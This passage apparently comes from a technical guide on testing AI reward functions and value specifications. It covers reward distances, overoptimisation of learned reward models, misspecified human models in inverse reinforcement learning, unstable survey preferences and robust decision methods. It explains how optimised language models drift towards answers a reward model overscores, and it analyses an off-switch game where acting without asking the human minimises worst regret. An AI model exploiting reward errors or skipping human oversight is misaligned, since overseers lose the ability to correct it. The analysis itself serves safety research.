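where the length is the one that remains after removing irrelevant differences. For the robot, that length is 4.14. The gain per unit of distance is also 4.14 on the first leg, and 0.71 along the side. The angle between the two penalties is 26 degrees, which makes the threshold 1.81, so the robot stops at the side with a true reward of 2.95. Any θ above about 10 degrees would stop it there.

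The rule protects against the worst reward function within the angle θ, but this can lower the reward. If the right penalty were 0.5, which is also within 26 degrees, stopping at the side would yield 7.15 points a day instead of 8.5. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If θ is too small, the protection may fail completely, so anyone using this kind of cautious optimisation still has to justify their choice of θ.

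### Low error before optimisation, high regret after it

Optimising a system for a reward learned from data moves the system towards whatever that reward scores highly, including anything it scores highly by mistake. Developers often defend a learned reward by citing its low average error on test examples, but those examples come from the system as it was before optimisation.

Suppose half of a language model's answers are good, with a true score of 1, and half are poor, with a score of 0. The learned reward scores every answer correctly except for one in 10,000, a trick answer that deserves 0 but gets 3. Its typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.03. Developers usually train the model to maximise its reward minus a penalty λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability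 by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| Penalty λ | Share of trick answers | Average true score | Same, with a perfect reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The test error is the same in every row, because it describes the starting model.

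Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. If both rewards are bounded, the loss from optimising the proxy is at most a constant times the typical error under the starting model. But that constant depends on λ, and the exact expression for the loss contains e^(error/λ). For the trick answer, this factor is about 20 when λ is 1 and over 3 million when λ is 0.2. Low typical error therefore guarantees low loss only for a specified strength of optimisation.

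The distribution of the errors matters as well as their average size. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers a proxy equal to the true goal plus an error. Strongly optimising the proxy keeps helping when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, it stops helping and eventually does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) bounds the proxy's overestimate by how far a method can move the system from where it started. This bound is useful only if the tester can also bound the error at each distance, which the paper treats as a separate empirical problem.

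*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximises a proxy for the true reward. A sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. When the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, a little information is enough for some proxy to improve on the status quo. A specification's success in a weak system may therefore be little evidence that it will work in a strong one.

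More data raises the safe strength of optimization, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study rewards learned from M comparisons between answers, with a limit K on the KL divergence. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so K should grow only as fast as log M. They also trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a much larger reward model in place of the human. The peak gain was close to linear in √log M. Over that 500-fold range of data, √log M rises by only about 40%.

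### When distance and accuracy fail to predict results

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which a language model writes reward code for a simulated robot, trains the robot and revises the code. On ten manipulation tasks, the EPIC distance between these rewards and the benchmark designers' own was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But the distance did not reliably predict which trained robots scored best on a task. The correlation between distance and score was −0.08 pooled over the ten tasks and +0.08 over four tasks with other simulated robots. On individual tasks it reached 0.4 in either direction.

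This does not contradict the regret bounds, because the manipulation score was the rate of task success, not the total under the designers' reward, and a limited training run may not get near the optimal policy. The designers' reward is also not always a good standard, so a small distance from it does not show that a reward function is good. Nine walking and crawling policies earned more than 75% of the designers' reward, yet human raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

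Reward models for language models are usually judged by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which they score the better answer higher. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. Accuracy predicted the gain in true reward poorly, with a correlation that stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the measure to ignore errors that should be harmless.

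They attribute part of this to how training moves probability between answers. Suppose the best answer scores 1 but is rare at first, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and is common, and all the others score −1. Training on these correct scores can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 prevents this, and the model moves directly to the best one. An error that a distance measure would count as large can therefore help training.

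Conversely, two rewards at a STARC distance of zero are guaranteed to have the same ideal policies, but a training run of fixed length may still produce different ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward much more slowly than a less accurate one, if its scores barely differ between the answers that the model being trained initially gives. The simplest case is positive scaling. Dividing every reward by 100 leaves the STARC distance at zero, but plain gradient training then takes 100 times as long unless the algorithm rescales the rewards.

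### A procedure for comparing versions

The distances and the practice of testing at several strengths are established in research on reward learning. The following way of combining them into a test for value specifications is a proposal.

1. Collect the versions of the reward function that informed people could defend, and fix the world model and discount rate.
2. Compute the STARC distance between each pair. If the world model is in dispute, repeat the calculation under each alternative and add EPIC.
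3. Optimise each version at several strengths, always from the same starting policy.
4. Score every resulting policy under every version, and plot its regret against the strength of optimisation.

For small models, the tester can set the strength k with the formula used earlier for the railway junction. The table gives the regret of a delivery robot that optimises a penalty of 1.5, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

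| Strength k | Regret if 0.5 is right | Regret if 1.5 is right | Regret if 2.5 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 39% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 7% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 25% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 28% |

Regret falls all the way down the first two columns. In the last column, it falls until about k = 0.7 and then rises, which a test at only one strength would not have shown.

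The simplest way to vary the strength for a language model is best-of-N sampling, in which the system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Aouad and colleagues used values of N up to 8,192. The conventional measure of this strength is log N − (N − 1)/N, so each doubling of N adds a little less than 0.7. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N comes close to the largest possible gain at each KL divergence, while two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fall well short. A regret curve based on today's training runs may therefore look safer than one from a better optimiser.

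Monteiro Paes and colleagues also provide a way to draw the curves without any training. If r is the version being optimised and r′ the version that judges the result, the expected gain is

Cov(r′, e^(r/λ) / E[e^(r/λ)])

where the covariance and the expectation are over the starting model's answers to a prompt. The tester scores one batch of answers under every version and reuses it for every pair and every λ. Fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough in their experiments, but they needed more when λ was small. Rare errors are the weak point: a batch of 1,000 would contain the one-in-10,000 trick answer only about 10% of the time, and the other 90% of batches would show a curve that never turns. The tester should therefore also read the highest-scoring answers from the largest best-of-N run.

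If the system is already in training, the tester can monitor whether the proxy and true scores are diverging. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between the two over a moving window of recent answers. A correlation near 1 means the proxy still follows the true score, and a drift towards 0 is a warning. Where no true score exists, the tester can track the proxy's correlation with each rival version of the reward function instead. The first version to stop correlating with the proxy shows which disagreement to settle before training continues.

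## Testing assumptions about the people who supply the values

Developers often derive different reward functions from the same record of human choices because they make different assumptions about how people act on their values.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is known as inverse reinforcement learning. It always needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for how a person with a given reward function would act. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common:

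- Optimality: the person always takes the best action.
- Boltzmann rationality: the person takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is the total reward she can expect after that action. A larger β means fewer mistakes, the reverse of β in the off-switch game.
- Maximum causal entropy: the person maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random.

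When people compare two options at a time, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score s and assumes that

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1.

Suppose the developer of the delivery robot studies a human courier, who takes the fast route on 26.3% of days, takes the slow route on 71.5% and stays in the depot on 2.2%. Under Boltzmann rationality, the difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, divided by β. If β is 1, the slow route is worth about 1 point more than the fast one and 3.5 points more than the depot. A penalty of 2.5 points per near miss would produce those differences.

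No simple model of this kind describes people accurately. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods assume a constant discount rate and indifference to risk. People tend to discount hyperbolically, being most impatient about short delays, and they often care about risk. Learning the behavioural model from the same data as the reward doesn't solve the problem. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that a learner looking for the simplest combination of behavioural model and reward that explains the data always has degenerate solutions available, such as that the person wanted to do everything she did, including her mistakes. The behavioural model is therefore a structural premise, and the tester has to find out how much depends on it.

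### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate define robustness to misspecification precisely. The developer assumes a behavioural model f, but the person follows a different model g. The learner looks for a reward function that produces the observed behaviour under f. The assumed model is ε-robust to misspecification with g if the inferred reward is always within STARC distance ε of the true reward, whatever the true reward is.

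The model f must also stay within ε when it is correct and be able to explain any behaviour that g can produce. The optimality model fails the first condition when ε is small. A courier who always takes the fast route could have any near-miss penalty below 2, and those penalties rank the other policies differently.

In the other two models, no error in the noise level changes the order of the policies. For example, if the developer assumes that β is 0.5 instead of 1, the slow route's advantages only double, to 2 and 7 points.

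This guarantee holds only if the learner can rescale the whole reward. Suppose the developer instead fixes each delivery at 1 point and estimates only the near-miss penalty w, using days when the courier had to drive. She chose the slow route on 73% of those days. The slow route scores 2w − 4 points more than the fast one, so the estimate is w = 2 + 1/(2β).

| Assumed β | Estimated penalty w | Robot's route |
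|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | Slow |
| 0.5 | 3 | Slow |
| 0.1 | 7 | Depot |

A developer who thinks the courier is very erratic concludes that the courier must hate near misses to choose the slow route so often, and the robot then never leaves the depot. Anyone who fixes one weight by hand and learns the others should therefore also vary β.

### Why a tiny error in the discount rate can matter

Errors in the discount rate are much more dangerous in theory. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed rate differs even slightly from the person's real one, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of any error in the assumed probabilities of moving between states.

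The cause is potential shaping, because the amount of reward that has to move back at a later step depends on the discount rate. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a three-state world, which could represent a driver who can go straight home or charge her van on the way. Going straight home is worth 1.5 points. Here are two possible reward functions for the detour:

| | First leg | Second leg | Total at 10% per step | Total at 11% per step |
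|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Version B | −100 | 112.2 | 2.00 | 1.08 |

A driver who discounts at 10% behaves identically under both versions, so observing the driver cannot distinguish them. At 11%, the driver would still take the detour under version A but would go straight home under version B. If the amounts in version B were about ten times larger, the same change would occur at 10.1%.

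If the amounts are large enough, two reward functions can fit the same behaviour yet rank policies almost oppositely at a different discount rate. Reward functions with opposite rankings are a distance of 1 apart, so any reward function the learner infers must be at least 0.5 from one of the two.

Errors about the world work similarly. A person on an icy grid might be equally likely to move right, up-right or down-right whenever she tries to go right. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another takes away 1 point for moving straight right and gives 2 points for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per attempt, so she behaves the same way under either. If a robot that never slips learns the second function, it will avoid going right.

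Skalse and Abate also show that a small error in the observed behaviour can completely reverse the inferred reward. A courier who takes the fast route on 50.1% of days seems to prefer it slightly, while one who takes it on 49.9% of days seems to prefer the slow route slightly. STARC ignores the size of preferences, so it scores this difference as a total reversal. Regret measured in the courier's own points would be tiny, so this result is less alarming than the one about discounting.

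All of these are worst-case results. Version B is an odd explanation for why someone charges a van, and a learner that favours simple rewards would be unlikely to choose it. If the developer rules it out by assuming that the first leg is worth nothing, a learner that wrongly assumes a rate of 11% estimates the second leg at 2.22 points instead of 2.2, an error of about 1%. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, provided the true reward is still among those allowed. That restriction is also a premise, so the tester should add it to the list.

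### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion after a negative result. For any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded choices, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible. This person overvalues exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider this bias unlikely in practice because real people would have no reason to have it.

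Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. For every action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against the reward parameters θ, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. One consequence is that an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises can't become more likely again later. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

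The divergence is the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations she encounters. Halving it halves the limit on the expected error. Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence is at most proportional to an error in the discount rate or in the person's beliefs about the world.

The constants can make the limit on the squared error too large to be useful as a number. One of the paper's test worlds has five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount rate of about 2% per step. If the learner assumes 3%, the formula allows a divergence of up to about 670, which is then multiplied by 2/c to get the limit. But the learner only considers reward values between 1 and 4, so the squared error can't exceed 9. The theorem is a reason to work on better models of people, but researchers can't use it to certify a particular model.

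The assumption can also fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best action when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Very strong preferences cause a different problem, because they increase the multiplier 2/c. For a single Bradley-Terry comparison with an unknown score difference, c is the smallest value of P(1 − P) over the differences that the developer considers possible. If P can be as high as 0.9, the multiplier is about 22. If P can be as high as 0.99, the multiplier is about 202, so the same modelling error could do about nine times as much damage.

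### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues first simulated people crossing a grid towards a goal, with a smaller reward at a nearer stopping point. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. The learner had to infer the value of the goal from their behaviour. In all three versions of the grid, small divergences between the learner's model of people and the simulated people's behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value.

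The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the play of simulated people who misjudged the engines' power or were still learning the game.

They then recorded ten real players and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the learner's assumed model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation policy, its estimate of the pad's position improved. There was no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake.

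This is encouraging, but the learner only had to infer one number in each experiment. That rules out anything like version B of the van driver's reward, so the experiments couldn't reveal the problem that Skalse and Abate identified. Pooling ten players also averages out the differences between them. Chan and colleagues found evidence for both sides, according to the 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate. Wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

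The two sets of theorems are compatible because they answer different questions.

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | STARC distance between orderings of policies | Squared distance between reward parameters |
| Cases covered | The worst case over all allowed rewards | The average over data sets |
| Rewards that fit the data | Usually many | Exactly one, by assumption |
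| Condition on behaviour | The model ignores shaping, as all standard ones do | Strong log-concavity |
| Slightly wrong discount rate | No guarantee below 0.5 | Limit on expected error proportional to the mistake |

Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely single out one reward function, and that similar parameters can lead to very different behaviour. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. A tester's choice between the optimistic and pessimistic results depends mainly on how many unknowns the learner has. If it has only a few weights to learn, on features that people have checked, the optimistic result is the better guide. A neural network that can assign any reward to any step is much closer to the pessimistic case.

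A developer can find out which case applies by adapting the method of Hong and colleagues. The tester picks a plausible reward function, simulates people whose behaviour differs from the model the developer's inference assumes, runs that inference on their choices and checks whether the recommended policy changes. The test needs no new human data, and the tester already knows the correct reward function.

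### Mistakes about what people could choose

A learner also needs to know which options people had to choose from. The 2023 and 2024 papers by Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that mistakes about those options can be catastrophic.

In the delivery example, suppose a bypass would allow 10 deliveries a day with no near misses, but it was closed while the developer was recording the courier. She took the slow route every day, with 6 deliveries and 1 near miss. The developer doesn't know about the closure and assumes that she always chose the best of the three routes.

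Let b be the value of a delivery and h the penalty for a near miss. If the courier preferred the slow route to the bypass, then 6b − h is at least 10b, so h is at most −4b. If she also preferred the slow route to the fast route, with its 10 deliveries and 3 near misses, then h is at least 2b. If b were positive, h would have to be both negative and positive, which is impossible. So unless she is indifferent to everything, b must be negative, meaning she dislikes making deliveries. A robot that learned this reward would stay in the depot, even after the bypass reopened.

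A noisy model of the courier would weaken the conclusion by treating some of her choices as mistakes, but it would still shift the estimates in the wrong direction. The same can happen when people don't know an option exists. If the woman with the medication never chose a silent wristband alarm because nobody had told her about it, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she prefers to be woken by a voice.

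### Strong preferences in pairwise comparisons

Bradley-Terry scores let a developer predict comparisons that nobody has made. If people have compared i with k and k with j, the model implies an answer for i against j, because the odds multiply:

odds of i over j = (odds of i over k) × (odds of k over j)

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that this prediction is unstable when the preferences behind it are strong. Its example has three options, i, j and k, which can be thought of as two good answers to a question and a bad one. People prefer k to j only 2% of the time.

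| P(i over k) | Odds of i over k | Predicted P(i over j) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 49 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 0.995 |

A change of two percentage points in one preference moves the prediction from a tie between the good answers to near certainty. Around the middle row, a small change in the preference changes the prediction by about 22 times as much. The paper reports the last prediction as 0.96, and as 0.95 in another passage, but its formula gives 0.995.

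Ordinary survey samples can't measure a strong preference precisely enough to predict other preferences from it. Suppose i beats k in 99 of 100 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for P(i over k) runs from about 0.946 to 0.9997, so the predicted probability of i over j could be from 0.26 to 0.99. Asking 100 people to compare i and j directly would measure that preference to within about ten percentage points. Developers should compare good answers with each other instead of relying on how rarely each loses to a bad answer.

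Strong preferences seem to be common in some reward models. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two of them on 8,552 pairs of answers from a public data set. In 21% of pairs, the model with 70 billion parameters assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to the answer that people had chosen, and in 14% it assigned that answer a probability below 0.05. For the smaller model, the figures were 2% and 0.3%. So two reward models for the same task can differ greatly in their exposure to this problem.

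Xu and Kankanhalli then tested whether trained language models show the same instability. They made up data about preferences among dogs, cats and birds and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on it with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The first animal beat the second in 99% of samples. They varied the rate at which the second beat the third from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and included no samples comparing the first with the third.

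The trained models' preference between the first and third animals swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. A second language model, Zephyr-7B, behaved similarly. When the first animal beat the second in only half of the samples, the changes were more gradual. But some large swings fell outside the regions where the formula predicts them. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest the models' existing biases or difficulties in training may be responsible. The experiment is good evidence that strong preferences make training less predictable, but a tester can't rely on the formula to predict exactly where a language model's preference will flip.

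They recommend asking people to rank three or more options at once because this shrinks the region of high sensitivity. But their comparison treats all combinations of probabilities as equally likely, and the probability of any one complete ranking tends to be small. It would be worth testing longer rankings on real data before paying to collect them.

### Testing the questions

A survey can misrepresent people's values if it leaves out the answer they want to give, even when the model of how they choose is perfect. Respondents to the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars had to pick one side. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating the two sides equally, and most people chose it.

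A survey that forces people to choose whom a self-driving car should spare can record majority support for a preference that only a minority hold. Suppose 60% of respondents want the car to ignore age and 40% want it to spare the young. If the first group has to choose and 70% of them pick the younger person, the survey records 82% support for sparing the young. A Bradley-Terry model converts this into a score difference of about 1.5 in favour of youth, and a car that maximises the score will always spare the younger person, even though most respondents wanted it to ignore age.

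People also give different answers to the same question on different days. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They ran two studies, one with 30 participants and one with 82. Participants answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, and the researchers reordered the patients or their features to make the repetition less obvious.

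On questions where almost everyone agreed, participants in the larger study gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On controversial questions they departed from it 12% to 14% of the time, and across both studies this rate ranged from about 10% to 18%. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain this, because the larger study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Given how much participants varied, the same person's answers to the same controversial question would differ roughly a fifth of the time if it were asked twice. Most surveys of moral preferences for AI ask each question only once, so they can't detect this inconsistency.

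These figures matter for the off-switch game, where the robot in the base case stops asking if the human's error rate exceeds 16.5%. If the robot counts every reversal as an error, it keeps asking at a reversal rate of 10% but acts without asking at 18%. But the reversals were concentrated on questions that people found difficult, presumably those where neither option seems much better. This is some evidence for the model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. Under that model, the robot keeps asking up to an error rate of about 26%.

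### Noise or a change of mind

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed between three and five sessions. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. More than 1,400 people started the study, so the results describe those who kept coming back, and others may be less consistent.

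The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Some participants considered fewer factors as time went on, while others seemed to vary at random. For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, a trained model's error rate was 5% to 16% higher than for stable people, and it rose over time.

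When people reverse an answer, the right response depends on why they did. Averaging their repeated answers is sensible if they were tired or distracted. If someone thought about the question and changed her mind, averaging mixes her considered view with one she has given up. Choices alone rarely show which happened, so testers should ask people in the survey why they reversed an answer. Where the reason remains unclear, testers can fit the reward separately to the first and last sessions and check whether the recommended policy changes.

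Interviews can also show that the form of the reward is wrong. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 members of the public explained their kidney allocation decisions. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, four changed an opinion during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. A standard model that adds up weighted features can't represent a threshold. If someone ignores a patient's drinking unless it exceeds three drinks a day, such a model will still rank a patient who had none above one who had two. Twenty people are too few to show how common these rules are, but enough to justify testing a model that includes them.

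### A checklist of swaps

The list below combines these results into a proposed test. The tester can make every swap except the one for answer format using existing records, provided those records include repeated questions. After each swap, the tester refits the reward, optimises it at the same strength as before, and records any flip and the regret.

| Premise | Swap to run | Evidence that could settle it |
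|---|---|---|
| Noise level | Halve and double β, keeping any hand-set weights fixed | Repeated questions |
| Pattern of errors | Replace a constant error rate with one that falls as the stakes rise | Reversals sorted by difficulty |
| Discounting | Try nearby rates, then hyperbolic discounting | Choices between rewards at different delays |
| People's beliefs | Replace the true probabilities with the ones people believe | Asking people to predict what will happen |
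| Available options | Remove any that people may not have had or known about | Records of what people saw |
| Form of the reward | Add thresholds and interactions between features | Interviews |
| Strong preferences | Cap probabilities at 0.95, or leave out comparisons with very bad options | Direct comparisons between good options |
| Answer format | Add "treat them equally" and "I can't compare these" | A new survey with half the sample on each format |
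| Time | Fit the first and last sessions separately | Asking people why they changed an answer |

The tester should start with the discount rate and the available options, because small mistakes there can have the largest effects. The tester should also test related swaps together, since people who misunderstand the world may also be unaware of some of their options.

If two fitted rewards imply different policies, the tester can search for a question to which they predict different answers, then ask the same people that question. In the bypass example, it would be enough to ask whether the courier would take the bypass if it were open.

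## Testing when no probabilities can be agreed

Like the variance shares, the average result of a joint test depends on the probabilities the tester assigns. If the eight cases of the off-switch game have equal weight, asking is worth 0.013 less on average than acting at once. If the chance that the human makes no mistakes is 60% instead of 50%, asking is worth 0.008 more. The recommendation changes from acting to asking at 56%. Before launch, a developer may be unable to tell 50% from 60%, and for disputed values there may be nothing to measure.

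The result of giving every case equal weight depends on which cases the tester lists, so equal weights are not neutral. The eight cases use error rates of 0 and 20%. Adding 1% as a third possibility, with equal weights again, puts asking ahead by 0.018, although nobody has learned anything about the human.

### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making (RDM) avoids these weights by starting from a proposed design and looking for the conditions in which it fails. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes RDM as a loop in which analysts suggest candidate strategies, find clusters of futures where they do badly, and weigh the trade-offs of protecting against those futures. For a value specification, the candidates are draft specifications or policies, and the premises to vary come from the XLRM table.

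*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Southern California water agency used the method. The agency's 2005 plan relied on large increases in groundwater and recycled water and ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan under 200 combinations of assumptions. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

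Statistical analysis traced the failures to three conditions: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and larger climate effects on imported water than expected. The plan did poorly only when all three occurred together. RAND then tested revisions. One kept the same early investments but checked supply against demand every five years and corrected any large gap, which cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with some extra recycling and storage at the start, which failed in 25 cases. Making every improvement immediately would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

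In a second example, one convenient assumption decided the result. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They had no way to predict whether a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners after an attack, so they assumed it would pay nothing, which was itself a prediction. RAND varied 17 parameters and found that the two most important were the chance of a very large attack and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. At almost any share above zero, renewal saved taxpayers money.

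RDM still requires judgement. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, applied it to flood planning on a river modelled on the Dutch Waal. They found that the result depends on the path the analyst takes, and that the method gives no direct guidance on many of the choices along the way, including how to fix the weaknesses it finds. Two teams could start from the same draft specification and finish with different ones, so each should keep a record of the revisions it rejected.

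### Finding the failing cases with PRIM

Scenario discovery is the search for conditions that make a design fail. Its main algorithm is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. PRIM starts with a box that contains every case. It tries cutting a thin slice from either end of each premise's range, makes the cut that leaves the box with the highest proportion of failures, and repeats. This produces a series of shrinking boxes, from which the analyst picks one.

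Analysts choose a box by its coverage and density. Coverage is the fraction of all failing cases that lie inside the box, and density is the fraction of cases inside the box that fail. A small box usually has high density but low coverage. Kwakkel and colleagues also check whether each limit of the box is statistically significant, because a limit can raise the density by chance.

The off-switch game is small enough to do this by hand. From here on, m is the true average value of such actions, which the designer doesn't know, instead of the robot's belief. In this test, m takes five evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, p takes five from 0 to 0.2, and c takes the values 0, 0.05 and 0.1, with s = 1. The first design always asks, and it fails if acting at once would be worth more than asking.

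| Box | Cases inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 75 | 24 | 32% | 100% |
| m at least 0.5 | 45 | 24 | 53% | 100% |
| m at least 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 88% |
| m at least 0.75, p at least 0.05 | 24 | 20 | 83% | 83% |
| m at least 0.75, p at least 0.1 | 18 | 17 | 94% | 71% |

The last box means that asking fails when the actions are very good on average and the human makes mistakes at least 10% of the time. The box doesn't include the cost of asking, but that cost is 0.05 or more in all seven failures outside the box, so the tester should run PRIM again on the remaining cases before deciding that cost doesn't matter.

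The designer can now try two revisions. The first is to act at once inside the box and ask everywhere else. The second is to keep asking but give the human a checklist. Suppose the checklist halves the error rate and adds 0.02 to the cost. The table compares the two revisions, using the reviewer's 5% limit on harmful actions from the base case.

| Design | Cases where the opposite choice is worth more | Cases where a harmful action goes ahead more than 5% of the time |
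|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 24 | 15 |
| Act at once inside the box | 8 | 33 |
| Ask with a checklist | 18 | 0 |

The checklist is better than the original design on both counts, so the original can be dropped. The choice between the remaining two options depends on whether the limit is negotiable. Acting inside the box also requires records good enough to show which households are in it. As a rule of thumb for such decisions, Kwakkel and colleagues build in a permanent fix for any factor that appears in every failure box and monitor the factors that appear in only one.

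Analysts can also have a computer propose the designs. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three ways of doing this on a standard test problem, in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake that may suddenly become permanently polluted. The first method optimises for a single reference scenario, the second repeats the search for several scenarios chosen because earlier solutions failed in them, and the third optimises robustness across a whole set of scenarios. Methods that took more account of robustness found more robust solutions, but those solutions did worse in the individual reference scenarios. Bartholomew and Kwakkel favour the second method as a compromise, partly because it needs only a reasonable amount of computation.

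### Maximin, minimax regret and satisficing

If no design does best everywhere, the tester needs a rule for choosing one. Under maximin, the tester chooses the design with the best worst-case value. Under minimax regret, the tester chooses the design whose largest regret is smallest. Under satisficing, the tester sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the design that meets it in the most cases.

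Maximin can be extremely cautious. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, imagines finding four envelopes on the doorstep and being allowed to open one. One contains either $2 or between about $100,000 and $500 million. Another contains $201 or $202. Maximin picks the envelope with at least $201, because the other might contain only $2. Minimax regret picks the envelope that might contain millions, because the most anyone could regret is missing the $786 that a third envelope might contain.

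The eight cases of the off-switch game produce a closer contest. The designer has to choose one rule for the robot before learning which case is true. Acting is worth m and switching off is worth 0. Asking is worth m plus the surplus from the earlier table. The regrets are:

| m | p | c | Act at once | Ask | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.198 | 0 | 0.698 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.598 |
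| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.519 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 1.083 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.017 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| Worst regret | | | **0.198** | **0.250** | **1.083** |

Acting at once has the smallest worst regret, so minimax regret recommends a robot that never asks.

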